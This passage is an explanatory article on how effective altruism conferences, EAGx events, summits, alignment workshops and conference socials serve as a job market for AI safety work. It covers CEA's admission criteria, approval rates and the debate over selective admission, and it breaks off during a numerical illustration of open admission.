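# How conferences, workshops and socials work as a job market and meeting place for AI safety

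## The events and why a small field uses them to find people

AI safety is the field of research and policy work aimed at keeping advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. People who work in the field, or hope to, often meet at effective altruism conferences, small research workshops, and informal gatherings around the big machine learning conferences. These events partly fill the role that job advertisements and university careers offices play in older fields. People find jobs and grants through them, and sometimes co-authors.

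Effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use money and careers to do the most good, took shape about fifteen years ago, and AI safety is now one of its main causes. eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP, describes Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, as a key figure in the movement's early days who now distances himself from it. It also reports that EA has influenced staff at OpenAI and other AI companies, particularly those who work on safety. Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that AI safety currently gets the most emphasis, but that global health and development has for years received much more money.

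The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity, runs the movement's largest conferences, its online forum and its newsletter, and supports local groups. CEA reported 66 core staff at the end of 2025, up from 42 a year earlier, and operating costs of $21.8 million for the year (Zach and Oscar, 2026).

### The kinds of event

EA Global (EAG) is a series of large conferences run by the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which chooses the programme. Attendees come from all over the world and need an approved application. EAGx conferences are regional, and community members organise them with support from CEA's events team. CEA compares EAG and EAGx to TED and TEDx. Both offer a few days of talks and workshops, but attendees say they get the most value from one-on-ones, short private meetings that two people usually book in advance.

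CEA's descriptions of who EAGx is for differ slightly. IvanB's announcement of the 2026 EA Global series recommended EAGx to people newer to effective altruism and to those who support newcomers. *Announcing a new CEA supported local event series* describes both EAGx and EA Global as events for people who already know the ideas and want to get to useful work sooner. In practice the mix of attendees varies because each EAGx has its own standard for admission.

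EA Summits are aimed more clearly at newcomers. CEA tried three in 2024, in Brazil, Nigeria and South Africa, and supported nine in 2025. A local group runs each summit on a small budget, the application is minimal and much of the content is introductory. CEA puts less emphasis on one-on-ones there because it thinks two people who know little about the subject are less likely to make a useful connection and may reinforce each other's misconceptions. It asks organisers to bring in mentors instead. At a one-day summit, the mentors might talk among themselves while newcomers attend introductory sessions. The two groups would then meet, and some of the newcomers may be potential recruits.

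CEA launched an online outreach event, EA Connect, in December 2025. *CEA is growing again* (Li, McCurdy and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the largest event CEA has ever run.

Alignment workshops serve a narrower group. Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend, and these workshops are one- or two-day meetings of safety researchers whom the organisers invite or select. The research organisation FAR.AI runs the best-known series. CEA has run a comparable event for a wider set of professionals, the Summit on Existential Security, for decision-makers, researchers and funders who work on threats to humanity's survival. It grew from 168 attendees in 2023 to 213 in 2024, according to *Update on EA Global costs and 2024 CEA events team*.

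A social is an informal gathering on a theme, held during or alongside a machine learning conference such as NeurIPS. Thousands of researchers are already in town, most of whom would never think of applying to EA Global, and attending a social takes little more than an evening.

The table compares the events. The yearly totals come from Li and colleagues, who counted each person once for each kind of event they attended.

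| Event | Who runs it | Who may come | Size | What people do there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EA Global | CEA | Approved applicants from anywhere | 2,943 people in 2025; 1,596 at the London conference | One-on-ones, talks, workshops |
| EAGx | Local organisers with CEA's support | Approved applicants, mostly from the region | 3,238 people in 2025; venues for about 200 to 600 | Much the same, with a regional network |
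| EA Summits | Local groups with light support from CEA | Newcomers and mentors, after a minimal application | 1,095 people in 2025, or about 120 per event | Introductory talks, meetings with mentors |
| Virtual events | CEA | Chiefly people exploring the movement | 2,630 people in 2025 | Online sessions |
| Alignment workshops | Research organisations such as FAR.AI | Researchers whom the organisers invite or select | Far smaller than EA Global | Technical talks and discussion |
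| Socials | Volunteers, nonprofits, companies | Usually conference-goers, or anyone who signs up | From a few dozen people upwards | Unstructured conversation |

### EA Global since 2015

CEA has run EA Global since 2015 and had held 24 of these conferences by August 2025. The first two EAGx conferences took place on the same day in April 2016, in Boston and Berkeley. Effective altruism grew steadily until 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been the movement's public face, and a court later convicted him of fraud. Engagement with most of CEA's programmes fell moderately in 2023 and 2024.

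Attendance at EA Global recovered in 2025, rising 28% from 2,294 to 2,943 people, according to Li and colleagues. They single out two causes: CEA moved its East Coast conference to New York and sent more email encouraging people to sign up. The London conference in June 2025 drew 12% more people than the year before, making it the largest EA Global to that date, CEA's programme lead wrote in *A reflection on EA Global London*. EAGx grew more slowly. Li and colleagues report a 20% rise, but their own counts of 2,866 in 2024 and 3,238 in 2025 show a rise of 13%.

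CEA's earlier *Update on EA Global costs and 2024 CEA events team* gave a higher figure for 2024, 2,870 attendees across three EA Global events. That total must count attendances, because Li and colleagues counted each person once and found only 2,294 people. Someone who went to the Bay Area, London and Boston conferences is counted three times in the first figure and once in the second. The difference is 576 repeat visits, made by as few as 288 people if each went to all three conferences, or as many as 576 if each went to two. So between an eighth and a quarter of the year's attendees came more than once.

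The difference between counting attendances and counting people matters when judging CEA against its targets. CEA aimed for 3,500 in-person attendees at EA Global in 2025 and compared that target with the 2,870 figure, which counts attendances. The 2025 figure of 2,943 counts people, so it doesn't show that CEA missed the target. At the 2024 rate of about 1.25 conferences per person, those people would account for nearly 3,700 attendances. The count of people is more useful to an employer, since someone who attends twice is still one candidate.

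The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA)'s 2026 calendar included EA Global conferences in San Francisco in February, London in May and New York in October. Robinson cited the New York attendance to AFP as evidence that the movement was "on an up right now", but eNCA did not report the number. CEA also planned ten EAGx conferences and at least 22 EA Summits that year.

### The catastrophic-risk edition of 2024

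EA Global normally covers every cause in the movement, from malaria to farm animals. In February 2024 CEA devoted its Bay Area conference to global catastrophic risks, such as advanced AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war. Most of CEA's funding came from donors who put those risks first, notably a team at the foundation Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving). The Bay Area conference had also long attracted many people in AI safety, and people from other causes had told CEA that they found few colleagues there. CEA kept a single admissions process for all its conferences and let applicants judge whether the theme suited them.

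The events team had considered a conference on AI safety alone. It expected such a conference to attract people who would not otherwise come, and doubted that one on catastrophic risks would. But it felt that it lacked the expertise and standing to run an AI safety conference without a partner from the field. The catastrophic-risk conference it ran instead still leaned towards AI. *Review of EA Global Bay Area 2024 Global Catastrophic Risks* records 820 attendees and a complaint that the event focused too much on AI at the expense of the other risks.

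CEA dropped the theme for 2025. It had recommitted to what it calls principles-first community building, which means organising around the movement's general ideas instead of any one cause. It also noted that a large majority of the 2024 attendees said they would have come to an ordinary EA Global anyway. This suggests the theme did little to bring in new people, though CEA could only ask those who had come. A reader of the review raised the idea of an AI safety conference without the EA name, but the attendees' answers don't show how many machine learning researchers would go to one.

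After the change, CEA still expected AI and other catastrophic risks to be the focus of most attendees and about half of the programme at the 2024 London conference, which had no theme.

### Search costs and weak ties

Employers in AI safety cannot easily tell how good a candidate is. The field is young, and few degrees or job titles show that someone can pick a good research question or use sound judgement on a sensitive policy brief. CEA has had similar trouble hiring. Zach and Oscar write that few people have the context, values and skills for communications work in the movement, and that organisations compete fiercely for them. They add that staffing remained one of CEA's biggest bottlenecks in a year when it took on 38 people, including transfers.

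Newcomers, for their part, do not know which roles exist. Job boards list vacancies, but not the posts that an organisation would create if the right person turned up, or the projects that two researchers are still sketching. Even insiders have to ask around. In *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape*, Todd (2024) summarised more than 25 one-on-ones that he had held at the catastrophic-risk conference and a related summit, mostly with senior managers and researchers, about what the field needed and lacked. Distance is another obstacle, because many of the employers are in London, Washington or the San Francisco Bay Area, while many of the people who would like to work for them live elsewhere.

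Economists group such obstacles under search costs, the time and money that employers and workers spend on finding and assessing each other. George Stigler made the idea central to economics in the early 1960s. In the version that most textbooks use, an employer looks at candidates one at a time. Each look costs *c*, and the best candidate so far is worth *x*. Another look pays as long as the improvement it can be expected to bring is greater than its cost:

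E[max(*V* − *x*, 0)] > *c*

Here *V* is the unknown worth of the next candidate. If *V* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, the expected improvement is (100 − *x*)²/200. If each look takes effort worth 8 points, the employer should stop at the first candidate worth 60 or more. If it takes 2 points, the employer should hold out for 80. On average, the employer then sees five candidates instead of two and a half, uses 10 points of effort instead of 20, and hires someone better.

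A conference lowers *c* mainly by allowing many meetings on one journey. *A reflection on EA Global London* estimates that more than 10,000 meetings probably took place that weekend, or about a dozen per attendee if each involved two people. On a single trip to the 2026 London conference, researchers from MIT FutureTech (2026) met people from the grant-maker Longview Philanthropy, the research institute Epoch and the British government's AI institute, among others. The model makes conferences look better than they are in one respect, because it assumes that one look reveals *V*. A short conversation will show whether someone has read the literature and can explain a plan, but much less about whether they would carry it out. CEA argues that its application process helps with this, because filtering attendees raises the quality of meetings.

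In *The Strength of Weak Ties* (1973), the sociologist Mark Granovetter gave a reason, separate from search costs, why a chat with a near-stranger can be more useful than a call to a friend. If Anna is close to both Ben and Carla, she spends a lot of time with each of them, so Ben and Carla will probably get to know each other too. Close friends thus form clusters in which everybody hears the same news. A link between two clusters, which Granovetter called a bridge, will nearly always be a weak tie, because a strong one would have led people in the two clusters to get to know each other. News of a job in another cluster should therefore tend to come from an acquaintance.

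Granovetter tested this on professional and technical workers in a Boston suburb who had recently changed jobs. Of the 54 who had heard of the new job through a contact, about 17% saw that contact often at the time, 56% occasionally and 28% rarely. These numbers fit his argument but don't prove it, because most people have many more acquaintances than close friends. Acquaintances could therefore supply most of the leads even if each one were less useful than a friend.

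A physicist in Warsaw might want to test AI models for dangerous abilities, while a five-person team in London that does such tests hopes to hire once a grant comes through. The team hasn't advertised, and her friends are other physicists who have never heard of it. At EAGxBerlin, she has a one-on-one with a policy researcher who has no job to offer but used to share an office with the head of the team. He tells her about the team and sends an introduction the following week. She now knows about a job that isn't on any job board, and the team only has to read an email to get a first look at her. But the researcher has spent only half an hour with her and can't tell the team much about her work, so it will still want to set her a trial task and call her supervisor.

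## How EA Global decides whom to admit

The physicist from Warsaw and the policy researcher could meet at EAGxBerlin only because its organisers had admitted them both. To attend EA Global in London, the physicist would have to apply to CEA's events team, which mainly considers whether applicants understand the ideas of effective altruism and are ready to act on them in their careers. In 2024, CEA approved about 84% of applicants.

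### From the form to the decision

The form asks three short questions about applicants' work and plans. One past applicant reported spending three hours or more on the answers, which surprised other users of the EA Forum. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) doesn't mind rough prose and encourages bullet points. But in *What are EA Global and EAGx Events?*, CEA advises applicants to err on the side of writing more, because reviewers can judge people better when they understand their reasoning. CEA also likes details it can check, such as the name of any careers adviser who suggested applying.

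One member of the admissions team reads the application. If it is borderline, one or two others read it too. They may search for the applicant online, look at her LinkedIn profile or contact a reference. If they still can't decide, they ask her for more information without telling her what is missing.

Most applicants hear back within ten working days. Once approved, they can register for every EA Global that year, but they must apply again for the next year. If CEA rejects them, they can reapply after the deadline for that conference has passed. The system fills in their old answers, and reviewers judge the new application by the same standard as the first. Rejected applicants can also email CEA with information they left out, but this rarely changes the decision.

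CEA does not usually explain rejections. In *How CEA approaches applications to our programs*, Labenz (2022) wrote that CEA receives thousands of applications and that staff have better uses for their time than writing feedback on each. Staff also often have no useful advice to give, because the decision depended on something like how much the person would add to the event, and another reviewer might reasonably have disagreed.

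CEA sends direct invitations to people who work at relevant organisations and to others whom it expects to contribute a lot. A hiring manager at a well-known AI safety organisation may therefore get an invitation, while a candidate who hopes to work for her has to make a case on the application form. CEA sometimes asks the organisers of local groups to recommend members, but it still relies mainly on the application and has rejected people whom organisers recommended.

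The form can also help someone find work without a meeting. If an applicant agrees, the Centre for Effective Altruism may share her details with effective altruism organisations that are hiring or looking for guests for a specialist event. It discloses rejections only to people who need to know about them.

### Understanding the ideas and acting on them

CEA calls the first criterion "EA context". Reviewers care less about how long applicants have been involved than about whether they understand the core ideas. Taking part in a reading group, an introductory course or a research programme can help show this. Applicants may disagree with the movement's usual views if they explain why. CEA gives the example of someone who works on an unusual cause, admits that most of the movement doesn't consider it a priority, and argues that this is a mistake. Reviewers would look less favourably on an applicant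 who wrote that the same cause was obviously in line with EA principles, because they couldn't tell whether the applicant knew that others would dispute this.

The second criterion is whether the applicant is in a position to make progress in a career that follows from these ideas, or to help other people do so. Applicants don't need a settled plan. One of CEA's examples of a good answer comes from someone about to finish a PhD in molecular biology, who leans towards developing alternatives to animal protein but is also considering work on preventing pandemics. An applicant who writes only "I plan to start an AI safety organisation", with no details or sign of relevant experience, might be rejected. The biologist is less certain but gives reviewers some reasoning to assess.

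CEA's other examples of weak applications have similar gaps. Someone who plans to improve the world by volunteering at an animal shelter hasn't explained what this has to do with effective altruism. Someone who wants to start a university group has a relevant project, but may not have shown that he knows enough to run it. A student who uses machine learning to study cancer images could face the same difficulty, so CEA advises such applicants to explain why they chose their work, for instance to build skills or work with a particular professor. The Warsaw physicist could strengthen her application by naming the dangerous abilities she wants to test for in AI models and explaining how her training would help.

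CEA sometimes admits people who know little about effective altruism but who have skills the movement needs, such as those gained from 15 years of running and governing nonprofits, or who have good connections among philanthropists.

An applicant whose main aim is to meet like-minded people and discuss effective altruism is likely to be turned down. CEA is happy for people to make friends at EA Global, but it pays for most of each attendee's place in the hope that useful work will follow. It also wants the weekend to be worthwhile for senior professionals, whom other attendees are keen to meet. If a senior researcher spends half an hour on a pleasant chat, they have less time for people who need a supervisor or a job.

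The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) doesn't favour one cause over another, sets no quota for AI safety, and doesn't reject people for holding controversial opinions. But it looks closely at why applicants chose their cause, and counts it against them if they focus on something the movement doesn't prioritise and give no thoughtful reason. Someone who works on AI safety therefore probably has less to explain than someone who works on a cause that few people in the movement have considered.

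CEA also rejects people if it has serious concerns about their past behaviour, such as harassment or fraud. It sometimes rejects people for rudeness, overconfidence or too much self-promotion at an earlier event, and has admitted some of them after they improved.

An employer who meets the physicist at EA Global can assume that she knows the basic arguments and has thought about her career, but neither criterion tests whether she can do good AI safety research. Reviewers also see only a few short answers, a format that favours people who can explain themselves in terms the movement recognises. CEA withholds some details of its standards because it worries that applicants would tailor their answers to them.

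### Approval rates from 2019 to 2024

CEA has published the approval rate for applications in five of the six years from 2019 to 2024. The last column shows that rate multiplied by the number of applicants.

| Year | Conferences | Applicants | Approval rate | Approved (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Bay Area, London | 1,414 | 67.7% | 957 |
| 2021 | London | 1,768 | 91.9% | 1,625 |
| 2022 | Washington, San Francisco, London | 5,988 | 76.0% | 4,548 |
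| 2023 | Bay Area, London, Boston | 4,036 | 76.2% | 3,074 |
| 2024 | Bay Area, London, Boston | 3,460 | 84.5% | 2,922 |

The rate for 2021 is unusually high because the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) also invited people to attend online. The rate for 2019 is the lowest. At the end of that year, CEA tried to clear up some confusion about admissions with *More info on EA Global admissions* (2019), which linked to a forum post on why CEA used an application at all and how it had chosen the size of its recent conferences.

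Applications fell by more than 40% from 2022 to 2024. These years are easier to compare because CEA held three conferences in each. CEA suspects the causes included cuts to travel support, limited marketing, wider trends in the movement and people overestimating the bar for admission.

Between 2023 and 2024, the number of applicants fell by 576, but the number CEA approved fell by only about 150. Rejections fell from roughly 960 to 540. CEA may have lowered its bar, or people with weak applications may have stopped applying. Either change would raise the approval rate, so we can't tell from the rate how demanding the bar was.

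Admission rates also vary widely between groups of applicants. CEA's Uni Groups Team (2025) reported in *Uni Groups Team's Quick takes* that about three quarters of undergraduates who applied in 2024 were admitted. For the Bay Area conference in February 2025, about half of undergraduates applying for the first time were admitted. The 84% average is therefore a poor estimate of the chance of admission for a student who wants to get into AI safety and has never been to EA Global.

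Those student figures are the nearest public guide to approval rates in 2025. No approval rate is available for 2026, but Solar (2026), one of the organisers, wrote shortly before the May deadline that the London conference had already received more applications than the year before. He also described the bar as "more accessible than people often assume".

### Did CEA lower the bar?

In December 2024, CEA said its current admissions bar had been roughly in place since 2023, with small adjustments for 2024. The main one was to give less weight to EA background when an applicant had significant work experience, because CEA wanted more mid-career and later-career people to attend. CEA suspected that this change had helped raise the approval rate.

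This in effect lowers the bar for these applicants on one of the two criteria. An engineer with ten years in computer security, for example, could now get in with less knowledge of effective altruism than before, but the change did not help a student with the same knowledge. It had at most a modest effect on the total number admitted. If CEA had approved 2024's applicants at the 2023 rate, it would have admitted about 2,635, some 290 fewer than it did, and a change in who applied could explain part of that difference.

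In February 2026, Li and colleagues wrote that CEA hadn't changed the bar for EA Global in 2025. CEA had adjusted the bar for 2024 and kept it there the following year. The stated standard was therefore the same in 2024 and 2025, but a comparison of either year with 2023 would span the change.

It is harder to tell whether reviewers applied that standard equally strictly in both years. They rely on judgement, and CEA admits that they make mistakes. The move to New York and the extra emails in 2025 could also have attracted a different mix of applicants. An overall approval rate for 2025 would help only a little, because it would reflect any change in applicants as well as the reviewers' decisions.

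### Travel money is a separate decision

Admission does not guarantee that the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) will pay for travel. According to CEA's *Travel Support*, reviewers decide on an application before they can see any request for travel money, so asking for help can't hurt an applicant's chances. Applicants make that request on a separate form for each conference, as IvanB explained for 2026, and CEA expects them to try their employer or university first. Tickets normally cost $500, but students and people looking for work can ask for a free one.

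If CEA approves an applicant but refuses her travel money, she can still attend at her own expense. That may be manageable from Warsaw but could amount to a rejection for someone in Lagos. In 2024 CEA approved about 2,920 applicants, and 2,294 different people attended an EA Global. If the table counts each applicant once, at least 600 approved applicants did not attend, some because they couldn't afford to.

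Regional organisers also treat travel funding as separate from admission. According to the travel policy for EAGxCDMX, the 2026 conference in Mexico City, a refusal of travel support probably reflects limited funds rather than a low opinion of the applicant. In 2025, EAGxAustralasia's organisers found several scam applications from people trying to get travel support paid in advance.

### How EAGx differs

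Each EAGx team reviews its own applications. The Centre for Effective Altruism says the events are for people who know the core ideas, want to learn what to do with them, and live in or come from the region. An introductory course or equivalent reading is enough to meet the first requirement. Location matters more than at EA Global. If someone in Britain applies to an EAGx in Boston, the organisers may suggest one in Oxford instead.

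EAGx conferences have a lower bar for admission than EA Global, and undergraduates seem to get in more easily. The forum user OllieBase said that EAGx conferences in 2024 and 2025 approved about 82% of undergraduate applications, and about 76% of those from undergraduates applying for the first time. He was replying to Jemima (2025), who had posted the student figures for EA Global, and cautioned that he hadn't checked the data closely.

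EAGxNigeria, held in Abuja in July 2025, was much harder to get into. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *EAGxNigeria 2025* told applicants the form would take between 15 minutes and an hour. The organisers sought members of the Nigerian community, people who had spent at least 20 hours on EA material or worked for a related organisation, and others who had ties to the movement in Africa or could contribute to the programme. They received 917 applications without paid advertising and approved 443 (48%).

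The organisers had planned to accept only 200 people. As applications kept arriving, they more than doubled that number but also raised their standard for admission. They said afterwards that most of the people they rejected had sent good applications, but the conference had run out of room. The first EA conference in Nigeria, a summit in September 2024, had faced the same problem. Its organisers received 454 applications, not counting duplicates, and accepted 170 (about 37%), even though CEA intends summits for newcomers.

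EAGxNigeria rejected a far larger share of its applicants than EA Global did in 2024, although its stated requirements were lower. An approval rate depends on the number of applicants and places as well as the admission standard. Someone EAGxNigeria rejected might have been admitted to an EAGx elsewhere with the same answers, if they could have afforded the flight.

The organisers approved 443 people for the Abuja event, and about 290 came. The main hall could seat more than 400. The organisers spent about $64,000 on travel support, slightly more than on everything else combined.

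## The dispute over selective admission

The organisers in Abuja turned away good applicants because they had run out of room, whereas CEA says that EA Global has room to spare and that it turns people away because they don't meet its standard. In *Open EA Global*, a 2022 essay on the EA Forum, the blogger Scott Alexander argued that CEA should scrap the application and admit anyone who wanted to come. CEA's lead on EA Global replied at length in the comments, and much of the later debate has been about the same points.

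The outcome matters to anyone hiring in AI safety. A rejected applicant misses a weekend with people who might employ or supervise her. At an open event, an employer might find a candidate whom CEA's reviewers would have turned away, but he might also spend the weekend talking to people who have no interest in working for him.

### Alexander's case and CEA's replies

Alexander first pointed out that about 1,500 people had attended the latest EA Global, compared with 10,000 at the American Psychiatric Association's conference and 13,000 at NeurIPS. Since much larger conferences were possible, he concluded that EA Global was small by choice. People involved had told him they wanted an exclusive atmosphere, or wanted promising people to be able to find each other.

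CEA replied that it didn't aim for a particular size but admitted everyone who met its standard, which was why the conferences had grown along with the movement. It had booked a venue that could hold at least 2,500 people for its next Bay Area conference. But CEA then had to choose how high to set the standard instead of how many people to admit, so Alexander's first premise more or less holds. CEA also had some evidence that attendees liked the result, though it acknowledged that only people who had been admitted could answer its survey. After the San Francisco conference in 2022, 34% of respondents wanted more people at future events, 53% wanted the same number and 14% wanted fewer.

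In its reply, CEA did address one of Alexander's worries. He had stopped applying because he thought he would take a place from a student who would value it more. When he mentioned this in a group of five, two others said they had stopped for similar reasons. CEA said that no one it admitted took a place from anyone else. Readers then pointed out that CEA, in its acceptance email, asked people who couldn't come to free their spot for another applicant, and that a web page listed limited space as the most common reason for rejection. CEA called the wording out of date and changed it. People who stayed away to leave room for others had therefore drawn a reasonable conclusion from what CEA had told them.

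Alexander's second premise was that nobody can reliably spot promise. In early 2020, he and the journalist Kelsey Piper had spoken to a student group full of people with carefully planned careers. At their age, he had been teaching English in Japan for $20,000 a year, and she had been on leave from college, babysitting in exchange for room and board. A reviewer would have ranked both of them below the students who had come for their advice. But readers know about these two because they did well, so their cases can't show how often a reviewer would be wrong. CEA claimed only that applications carry some signal and that it was trying to improve the process. Both sides could be right, since reviewers can misjudge many applicants and still raise the average promise of those admitted.

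Alexander's better argument was based on Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops working well once people use it as a target. Reviewers can select only for their current idea of promise, while the movement says it is still searching for causes it has overlooked. The conversation Alexander remembered best from EA Global 2017 was with a recovering alcoholic who campaigned against social pressure to drink. He didn't think the man had found a better cause than malaria nets, but he doubted that a process designed to select mathematically gifted young people would have admitted him. CEA's willingness to admit applicants who explain an unusual view meets part of this objection, though it helps less with applicants who explain such a view badly.

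Alexander also argued that rejection drives people away, and described a friend who had volunteered at EA Global for several years until the organisers decided they didn't need the friend's help and wouldn't offer admission either. When something went wrong, they asked the friend to come after all, and the friend took some pleasure in refusing. CEA said that nobody on the team recalled the case, and that since 2019 it had required volunteers to meet the usual admission standard.

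In the comments, Alexander estimated the loss using figures he said he had made up. If CEA rejects 1,000 people a year, 5% of them leave the movement in anger or discouragement, and another 5% drift away who would have stayed after a good weekend, the movement loses 100 people a year. CEA's later approval data show that it turned down about 1,440 applications in 2022 and 540 in 2024. At Alexander's rates, which are still guesses, that would mean 144 and 54 people lost. CEA said an internal report had found a real but fairly small discouragement effect and had left it more worried about people who never apply.

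The last premise concerned the name. Alexander wrote that telling rejected people EA Global is only a networking event does little to comfort them, because everyone treats a conference with that name as the place where members of the movement meet, learn and enjoy themselves. CEA replied that it didn't define the event that way, and that perhaps it should change the name. A reader then quoted the conference's home page, which described EA Global as the series for the effective altruism community. CEA rewrote the page to match its admission criteria but kept the name.

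CEA pointed people below EA Global's admission bar to EAGx. Labenz wrote that EAGx, which then included virtual events, served about twice as many people as EA Global. That comparison is now weaker for anyone who wants to meet people in person, because EAGx drew only about 10% more people than EA Global in 2025. In 2022 CEA also confirmed that the movement had no conference with open admission. Some other events now have open admission, though most are local. Astral Codex Ten's *College EA Meetups Everywhere*, published in September 2026, lists 79 meetups at universities in 15 countries and promises that "Nobody at the door will quiz you". However, students are unlikely to meet a hiring manager from an AI safety organisation at one of these meetups.

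### How extra people could do harm

Alexander also offered compromises. CEA could open the conference but reserve Swapcard, the app attendees use to read each other's profiles and request meetings, for the 1,500 most promising people. It could admit 10,000 people and pay travel costs for 1,500. Or it could open EA Global and leave selection to specialist conferences on subjects such as AI. CEA liked the idea of specialist conferences but said it had no capacity to run them. CEA rejected restricting Swapcard because doing so would make some attendees feel like second-class citizens, and because many conversations at EA Global aren't booked in advance.

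Those unplanned conversations were the main point of disagreement. Alexander said he still didn't understand how extra people would hurt the most sought-after attendees. His example was an expert on plant-based meat, who is already surrounded by AI researchers, epidemiologists and development economists and has to plan her meetings carefully to talk to people in her own field. He asked whether it would make much difference to her if the crowd doubled and the newcomers were people still deciding on a career.

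One attendee wrote that he would probably stop going to EA Global if admission were open, because he had already found it tiring to be among so many people whose culture and priorities differed from his. Another said that selective admission made him more willing to accept meetings with people he didn't know.

The second remark matters more for a job market. The Warsaw physicist has no reputation among AI safety researchers, so a stranger who agrees to meet her is relying partly on CEA's judgement that she is worth half an hour. If CEA admitted everyone, well-connected people would still get meetings through friends, but she might find them harder to get. Open admission could therefore hurt some of the outsiders whom Alexander wanted to help. It is unknown how many attendees treat admission as a reference. Experience with conference size alone doesn't settle the question either. About 1,000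 people came to the largest EA Global of 2016, and some complained that it was too big and that they got lost in the crowd, but most attendees in 2022 were content with a larger one, which CEA credited partly to Swapcard.

### Constance Li's three rejections

Alexander's essay included an anonymous comment from a disillusioned applicant. Constance Li soon came forward as its writer, and *Case Study of EA Global Rejection + Criticisms/Solutions* (Li, 2022) described three rejections in less than a year.

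Li had found effective altruism in 2010, when the philosopher Peter Singer spoke at her university. She ran a campaign there that persuaded the dining halls to buy only cage-free eggs, and estimated that it redirected more than $2 million of spending. At the time, the movement was urging people to take well-paid jobs and donate, so she gave up her plan to become a vet and trained as a physician. Medical school and residency kept her away from organised EA until autumn 2021, when she attended an online EAGx.

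That winter she applied to EA Global London. She assumed the application was a formality and put little effort into it. CEA rejected her but accepted an undergraduate friend. On 19 April 2022 she applied to the Washington conference and heard nothing for four months. In July she wrote on Facebook that she felt disillusioned with the movement, and someone turned the comment into an anonymous tweet, which Alexander saw.

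Amy Labenz of CEA's events team saw the Facebook comment too, and on 15 August she talked to Li for more than an hour. Encouraged, Li went to an event held by the New York group three days later. On 22 August CEA rejected her April application. She reapplied on 6 September, this time spending two hours on the form. She named two prominent people who she thought would remember her work, including Sam Bankman-Fried. She wrote that her new medical practice was bringing in $60,000 a month and that she wanted to fund one or two jobs in animal advocacy, and she offered free medical advice to other attendees. On 12 September a friend recommended her to the admissions team and learned that it would probably reject her again. CEA rejected her the next day and declined to say why.

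Li published her account on 23 September. Labenz replied within hours that she had explained the first rejection during their call and suggested EAGx as a better fit, and that the post didn't reflect what she had told Li. CEA's policy was not to discuss applications in public, so she would not give the reason there. Li then agreed that she had come to understand there was a "distinct reason", but said she didn't trust CEA enough to believe that it was the only one, or a good one. The two also remembered the EAGx suggestion differently. Labenz had understood that Li wasn't interested, while Li thought she had only said that the online event clashed with a conference where she was speaking, and that the others required a flight.

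Since neither of them stated the reason, outsiders can't tell whether CEA made a mistake, as one reader complained. Li's post is better evidence of how an unexplained rejection affects an applicant. She speculated that CEA no longer cared about animals, that it had marked her as a troublemaker, and that reviewers disliked her remark about hoping to find a partner. The first theory occurred to her immediately and was the one that hurt. Another reader said that a rejection from the 2020 San Francisco conference, along with rejections from other EA organisations, was an important part of a depression that lasted two and a half years. That reader recovered after stepping back from the movement.

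Li also found a weakness in CEA's research on discouragement. As she understood it, CEA had looked at whether rejected people applied again. But the application form fills in old answers, so reapplying takes little effort, and someone can keep doing it while losing faith in the whole enterprise, which is roughly what Li had done. She proposed that CEA survey the people it rejects, let outsiders audit a random sample of decisions, and publish its internal report and its rejection rates. CEA published approval rates two years later.

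Li stayed close to the movement. In May 2023 she gave seed money to a network of animal advocates that had grown out of a newsletter, and in August she and a co-founder began working on it full-time. The network, now called Hive, received funding from Open Philanthropy in January 2024. In June 2024 Li published a retrospective on a conference about AI, animals and digital minds. That conference also took applications. In January 2025 she moved full-time to a project called AI for Animals, since renamed Sentient Futures. *Constance Li*, her forum profile, lists her as its founder.

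This record suggests that CEA rejected someone who met its second criterion, being well placed to act on what she learned at a conference. It also shows that she managed without EA Global Washington. Perhaps the conference would have brought her to the same work a year sooner, or the rejection pushed her to build something of her own. Her case is also easy to follow because she stayed and wrote about it, while the people in Alexander's estimate leave quietly and rarely write about what happened.

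### The exchange over the 84% approval rate

CEA published its approval rates in late 2024, hoping to persuade more people to apply. Several readers instead took the figures as a reason to abolish the bar. One of them commented on IvanB's post, *EA Global admissions bar*, and was addressed in CEA's reply as Scott (probably Scott Alexander). He asked why CEA, which approved 84% of applicants and believed that the bar's reputation scared off good people, didn't admit everyone except the most extreme cases. With the current applicants, he argued, this would mean admitting another 16% whom CEA would rather not have.

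CEA answered that the current applicants are a poor guide to who would apply without a bar, because they knew somebody would read their answers. If there were no bar, applying would take no effort, and CEA expected many more applications from people it would otherwise reject. It wasn't sure that enough good people would also come to make up for them. It also worried about chance meetings at lunch or after a talk, where people haven't read each other's profiles first. If the average attendee became a worse match, people might mingle less, and senior professionals might lose interest in coming.

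The first part of this answer is sound, because the 16% figure covers only people who apply when there is an admission bar. The number who would apply without one could be much higher, but CEA did not estimate it. One commenter doubted that it would be large, arguing that people with no interest in effective altruism would not give up a weekend for it.

Another reader noted that most business conferences admit anyone who pays. A price discourages casual visitors. EA Global Boston in 2024 offered an optional ticket of about $1,000, meant to cover the cost of one attendee. One forum user argued, with less than 80% confidence, that CEA should admit rejected applicants who were willing to pay it. This would address CEA's concern about money but not the one about chance meetings. It would also favour established engineers over students, whom many employers come to meet.

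Readers also suggested smaller changes. Group organisers could give strong members a referral code, or CEA could offer early applicants a shorter form and ask for the full one only if it was still unsure. CEA liked the short form but said it lacked the staff for a more complicated process.

One reader called the figure "a real spit in the face" for people CEA had rejected. CEA staff have often said that a rejection is not a judgement of a person's worth, but a forum user had objected in 2022 that admission is still associated with career success and status in the movement. A high approval rate makes that problem worse, because a person rejected when CEA turns away fewer than one applicant in six has more reason to think something was wrong with her application than if it turned away one in three.

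### An illustration of the open door

Some invented numbers can show how much CEA's answer depends on who would come. Suppose CEA's reviewers judged fit perfectly for the 3,460 applications of 2024, so that the roughly 2,922 applicants they approved were suitable and the other 538 were not. Suppose also that everyone CEA admits attends, and that open admission attracts 500 suitable people who had stayed away.

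If nobody else came, 3,422 of 3,960 attendees would be suitable, or 86%. But unsuitable people would hear about the open door as well. With *s* extra suitable people and *u* extra unsuitable ones, the suitable share is

(2,922 + *s*) / (3,460 + *s* + *u*)

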